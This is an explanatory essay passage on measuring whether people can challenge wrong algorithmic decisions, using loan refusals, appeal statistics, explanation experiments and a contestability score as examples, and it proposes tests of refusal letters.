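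There are ways to limit the side effects. Siddappa and colleagues found that setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results restored most or all of the lost alerts with almost no drawback. They also tried keeping the old model's scores for patients without the new data. A bank could likewise use its retrained model only for customers with a documented hospital stay and keep the old one for everybody else. Nobody outside that group would lose a loan because of the correction, but the old model would still make its other mistakes about them.

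## Testing whether affected people can use the process

A bank can record its reasons, hire careful reviewers and correct its software, yet leave most wrong refusals in place because customers never challenge them. To find out whether this is happening, the bank has to follow people from the refusal letter to the remedy. Researchers rarely do this. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how AI tools in the British justice system have been evaluated, reports that no study had examined the effects on an individual whose case went through an AI-assisted process.

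### Counting people at each stage

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises the six-stage procedure that Lyons and colleagues proposed: a decision, notice of the decision, notice that the person can contest it, an explanation, a way to lodge a challenge, and a review. A bank could provide all six without knowing whether anyone got from the first to the last. It could find out by counting the people who get past each stage.

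Suppose 1,000 customers lose loans because the bank has put someone else's debt in their files. The shares below are invented.

| Stage | Share who get past it | People left | How the bank could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the notice | 90% | 900 | Delivery records and calls to a sample |
| Understood it | 80% | 720 | Ask a sample what the bank decided and what they can do about it |
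| Saw a ground for challenge | 40% | 288 | Ask the sample what, if anything, is wrong with the decision |
| Filed a challenge | 50% | 144 | Log of challenges, including abandoned forms |
| Got a decision | 75% | 108 | Log of reviews |
| Obtained a remedy | 75% | 81 | Loans granted and files corrected |

No stage loses more than 60% of the people who reach it, but the losses multiply:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.081

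Only 81 of the 1,000 customers get a remedy. All 1,000 refusals are formally justifiable, so every one would pass an audit of the records. One measure of the gap between formal justifiability and use is the share of wrong but formally justifiable decisions that nobody corrects, which is 91.9% here. The bank could still truthfully report that it decided for the customer in 75% of its reviews.

The bank can also use the table to decide what to improve. If reviewers never missed an error, the number of remedies would rise from 81 to 108. If a better letter doubled the share of people who saw a ground for challenge, the number would rise to 162, provided the later percentages stayed the same. They might fall, because someone who needs help to spot the error may also need help to file.

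The bank can't calculate any of this from complaints alone, because it has to know which refusals were wrong. It could take a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody challenged, and check the debts with the creditors.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactual explanations test them with users. Yet much of the case for these explanations rests on the idea that people find them easy to understand.

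In an online experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. The first of four groups got no explanation. The second got feature importance scores, which show how much each detail of the house mattered to the prediction. The third got point counterfactuals, which describe a single alternative house that would have received a different prediction. The fourth got interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each detail.

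In the loan case, a point counterfactual could be "an income of €2,500 and three years in the job". An interval counterfactual could be "an income between €2,500 and €3,000 and between three and ten years in the job". Even the lowest values in those ranges score 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.51, so the bank would approve any combination within them.

The table compares each type of explanation with no explanation.

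| Task | Feature importance | Point counterfactuals | Interval counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the price after seeing the AI's prediction | No significant gain (p = 0.163) | No significant gain (p = 0.079) | Smaller errors (p < 0.05) |
| Estimate the price and guess the AI's prediction without seeing it | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
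| Choose whether to rely on the AI, with all details shown | No significant difference | No significant difference | Relied on the AI more often (p < 0.01) |
| Make the same choice with three of the ten details hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Point counterfactuals therefore didn't produce the expected benefit, although the trend was in their favour. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior to the other types of explanation, but that is too strong, because they also report no statistically significant differences between the types. Their results show that intervals helped more than no explanation, but don't establish whether intervals help more than point counterfactuals.

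The second task comes closest to testing whether people had learned how the model behaves, and none of the explanations helped people do it. Someone who has read one counterfactual may understand that case but still be unable to predict what the bank would do if her circumstances were different.

It also made sense for people in the experiment to trust the AI, because they generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed it. The loan applicant, however, has to notice that the computer is wrong about her, and an explanation that makes people rely on the computer more could make her less likely to notice. The study can't show whether that happens, because nobody in it had a decision to contest.

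### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People can also read an explanation correctly and then infer something that it doesn't tell them. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this by interviewing nine people about an application for a higher credit card limit. A small neural network scored each applicant's likelihood of approval from six inputs. The participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a chart showing how one applicant's score would change if only one input varied.

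Participants generally understood what each explanation contained. When the interviewer asked for something it didn't contain, they often made up a plausible answer without realising that they were guessing. For example, some inferred how important an input was from features of the curve on its chart. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details of how the software produced them, and people need those details to interpret the explanations correctly.

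The loan applicant could easily make this kind of mistake. Her two missed payments contributed −0.075 to her score, compared with the bank's average customer. She might infer that removing both would add 0.075, but it would add 0.10. The −0.075 is measured against an average of half a missed payment per customer, which she has no reason to know unless the bank tells her. She might also infer that the bank must have checked the payments before counting them, which would be a more harmful mistake.

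More information didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Participants also tried a dashboard with additional explanations and a chatbot that selected an explanation to suit each question. With either one, participants could get an answer to a new question and still hold an earlier misunderstanding.

The researchers therefore designed a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot says so, explains why, and supplies an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions for both feature attributions and the charts.

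The simplest way to apply this idea to a refusal letter is to add a one-line warning like those on an explanation card. But the participants were interpreting an invented applicant's result, and recognising the limits of an explanation is only a step towards contesting a decision. A refused applicant could learn that the attribution can't show whose debt it is and still not know whom to ask.

### When an explanation lowers the number of appeals

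Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin came closer to measuring contestation. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with AI assistance. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives the average scores on seven-point scales.

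| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations raised trust and lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 or 0.93 points. The average intention still stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so the explanations did not persuade everyone to accept the ruling.

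A lower intention to appeal can be a good result if the ruling is sound, because an explanation that convinces the losing side may spare them the cost and strain of a hopeless case. But the explanation might also have discouraged an appeal by making them feel better about the court, even if the ruling was wrong. Trust scores can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a court makes 100 rulings, 80 sound and 20 wrong, and tries two explanations.

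| Explanation | Appeals against the 80 sound rulings | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Informative | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Reassuring | 28 | 2 | 30 |

Both explanations reduce appeals from 50 to 30, and both could raise trust by the same amount. But people given the informative one appeal six more wrong rulings than they otherwise would, while people given the reassuring one appeal eight fewer. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to vary whether the ruling was wrong and give participants a fair chance of finding out. The results in the press release don't include this comparison.

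The explanations may have lowered people's intention to appeal partly by reassuring them. The researchers found that explanations built trust by making the process seem fairer, and that a feeling of respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, but they can do so equally well when their decisions are wrong. A useful follow-up would add a group that receives a courteous text with no information about the AI or the case. If that text lowered the intention to appeal as much as the real explanations did, the information in the explanations would be very unlikely to be the cause.

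There is still a serious argument for caring about trust. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally fair. A court that nobody trusts will struggle to do its job even if its rulings are correct. In two experiments, they found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when people had a hearing before the AI judge, and also when decisions were easier to interpret. But a hearing also lets a person submit a fact that the AI judge lacks, and a fairness rating can't show whether the judge would have used it.

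Another weakness of trust scores is that they depend partly on whether people got the decision they wanted. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer varied whether an AI's decision favoured the participant and how transparent the system was. The outcome was the strongest single predictor of trust and perceived fairness. A bank that surveys all its applicants could therefore raise its average score by approving more loans, without improving its refusal letters. The Dublin researchers avoided this problem by giving everybody an unfavourable ruling. A bank should at least report refused customers' scores separately.

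### What appeal figures can show

Records of real appeals avoid the problem of asking people to imagine a loss. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, often require approval before they pay for treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these insurers fully or partly denied about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 81.7% of those. The figures don't separate decisions by staff from decisions that relied on software.

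Content moderation produces similar figures. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a user can complain to a platform about a removed post or suspended account, and can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. According to the European Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. Platforms make many millions of moderation decisions in six months, by software and by hand, so very few of them reach these bodies.

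The reversal rate of about 82% can't be extended to all Medicare Advantage denials, because the people who appeal differ from those who don't. A doctor is more likely to appeal if the patient clearly qualifies for the treatment, which makes the rate too high an estimate of how many other denials were wrong. But a very ill patient with an excellent case may be too exhausted to appeal. Some reversals also follow from documents that the insurer didn't have the first time, so they don't prove that it misjudged the evidence it had.

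Simple arithmetic shows how little the reversal rate reveals. Treat every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld one as right. If *u* is the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then

share of all denials that were wrong = 0.117 × 0.817 + 0.883 × *u*

The first part comes to 0.096. If *u* is 0, insurers were wrong in 9.6% of all denials, and if *u* is 1, they were wrong in 97.9%. The appeal figures are consistent with any rate in between.

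An independent reviewer could narrow that range by examining a random sample of unappealed denials. Suppose she reads 400 and finds that 80 were wrong, so that *u* is about 0.20. About 27% of all denials would then have been wrong, and appeals would have corrected roughly a third of those errors. With a sample of that size, the margin of error for *u* is about four percentage points.

Similarly, if a bank reverses most of the refusals that customers challenge, its reviewers may be conscientious, its first decisions may be poor, or only customers with overwhelming evidence may bother to challenge them.

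### Scoring a system with a checklist

Tracking people takes time, so a deployer may prefer to score the system instead. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Contestability Assessment Score, which runs from 0 to 1. A rater uses a questionnaire to rate eight properties of the system, divides each rating by the highest possible rating, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

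The researchers illustrate it with a system that helps hospital radiologists diagnose chest X-rays. The system predicts whether disease is present and highlights the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

| Property | What it measures | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Whether the model is transparent or needs a separate explanation | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
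| Openness to contestation | Who can challenge a result | 1 of 2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | Quality of the logs | 6 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | Protection against retaliation or harm during a challenge | 1 of 1 | 0.12 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | Whether challenges lead to changes in the system | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | Whether anyone audits it, and how independently | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
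| Ease of contestation | Ten yes-or-no items, such as deadlines, fee waivers and help | 2 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | Users' ratings on a standard questionnaire | 25 of 50 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.551 |

No patient can start a challenge under this system, even though it scores above one half. The hospital doesn't tell patients they have a right to contest a diagnosis, and it has no formal appeal process. Moreira and colleagues describe the safeguards as "minimal", but the safeguards receive full marks because the rating only records whether any exist.

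The main fault is that the score adds up properties that depend on one another. A patient who cannot file a challenge gets no benefit from good logs. Openness and ease of contestation together carry a weight of only 0.19, so on the arithmetic alone a system that nobody can challenge could score 0.81. It could still score 0.59 without the marks for safeguards and adaptivity, which make little sense without challenges. Multiplying the shares of people who get past each stage instead gives zero if nobody can get past one of them.

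The weights also favour transparency over access. The bank's one-line formula would get the full 0.30 for explainability even if the bank never showed it to anyone. The researchers give explainability the largest weight because they think the other properties depend on it. That dependence is doubtful in the namesake case, where the applicant could successfully dispute the debt after seeing her file, without any explanation of the model.

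The paper's mathematical definition of contestability comes closer to what matters than its score does, because it includes the success rate of the group whose challenges to the system succeed least often. For the X-ray system, patients' success rate would have to be zero. The score omits this rate and has no other measure of whether challenges succeed.

The arithmetic needs checking too. The researchers estimate that a set of moderately feasible improvements would raise the hospital's score to 0.927, but their calculation keeps openness at a rating of 1 out of 2 while raising its contribution from 0.060 to 0.120. Either the rating should have been 2, or the contribution should have stayed at 0.060 and the total should be 0.867.

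Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the score relies on subjective assessments and may not suit every field. It can still help a deployer before launch, when there are no challenges to count. The individual answers are more useful than the total, because the hospital can see what to fix from "patients cannot start a challenge" but not from a score of 0.551.

### A test with right and wrong refusals

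A good process should lead people to challenge wrong decisions and leave right ones alone. The bank could test its refusal letters for this before it sends them to customers:

1. Recruit people who have recently sought credit, including some through debt advice charities and some who find official letters hard to read.
2. Give each person a short account of an imaginary borrower's life, with the borrower's bills, income and job, and some time to learn it.
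3. Send half of them a refusal that depends on a debt the borrower never had, and the other half a correct refusal. Nobody learns how many of the refusals are wrong.
4. Choose at random which version of the letter each person gets. One version should be courteous but uninformative, to measure the effect of reassurance.
5. Let people ignore the letter, ask for the file, call an adviser or file a challenge. Filing should take real effort, and they should earn a bonus for getting a wrong refusal reversed.
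6. Record who challenges, on what ground, and where the others stop.

Without the effort and the bonus, people would have little reason to hold back from challenging or to read carefully. About 100 people for each combination of letter and refusal would usually be enough to detect an increase from 40% to 60% in the share who challenge. Four letters make eight combinations, so the bank would need about 800 people.

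The results might look like these invented ones.

| Letter | Wrong refusals challenged | Right refusals challenged | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of missed payments only | 40% | 35% | 2.9 |
| Courteous but uninformative | 20% | 18% | 4.3 |
| Counterfactual | 50% | 30% | 4.0 |
| Date, amount and creditor for each payment | 75% | 20% | 4.1 |

If the bank chose the letter that people trust most, it would pick the courteous one, which exposes the fewest mistakes. The itemised letter exposes by far the most and prompts only slightly more needless challenges than the courteous one. The bank should report needless challenges separately from those that expose mistakes, because a needless challenge takes a reviewer perhaps 45 minutes, while an unchallenged mistake can deprive somebody of a home.

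The bank can also use these shares to estimate its workload. If 500 of its 10,000 refusals are wrong, the itemised letter would lead to 2,275 challenges, of which 375 are justified. The letter that gives only the number of payments would lead to 3,525, of which only 200 are justified. Even with the itemised letter, about five in six challenges would fail, so a low reversal rate wouldn't prove that the reviewers were careless.

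The hospital payment needs a separate test because people can reasonably disagree about whether the bank should excuse it. In that test, the researchers can record whether participants mention the illness and whether the reviewer addresses it, without counting the refusal as right or wrong.

The bank should also ask questions that can't be answered from the letter, such as whether anybody has checked who owes the debt. The correct reply is "I can't tell from the letter", and people who give a confident answer instead have drawn a conclusion that the letter doesn't support. The bank should report results separately for people who struggle with official letters, because a good average could hide poor results in this group.

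A trial with real customers should follow, because people find it easier to fight for, or give up on, an imaginary borrower's loan than their own. The bank can randomly choose which letter each refused customer gets, but it can't wrongly refuse people on purpose to test the process. After the deadline for challenges, an independent auditor should check a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. The bank must immediately correct every error the auditor finds and reopen the application, even though the deadline has passed. It should keep the period for challenges short, because some refused customers will be waiting for a loan they should already have.

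Somebody other than the bank should run both tests and publish the main measures in advance, because the bank saves money when fewer people complain. If the itemised letter does well with imaginary borrowers but real customers file barely more challenges, the bank should check its form, telephone line and deadline before rewriting the letter again.
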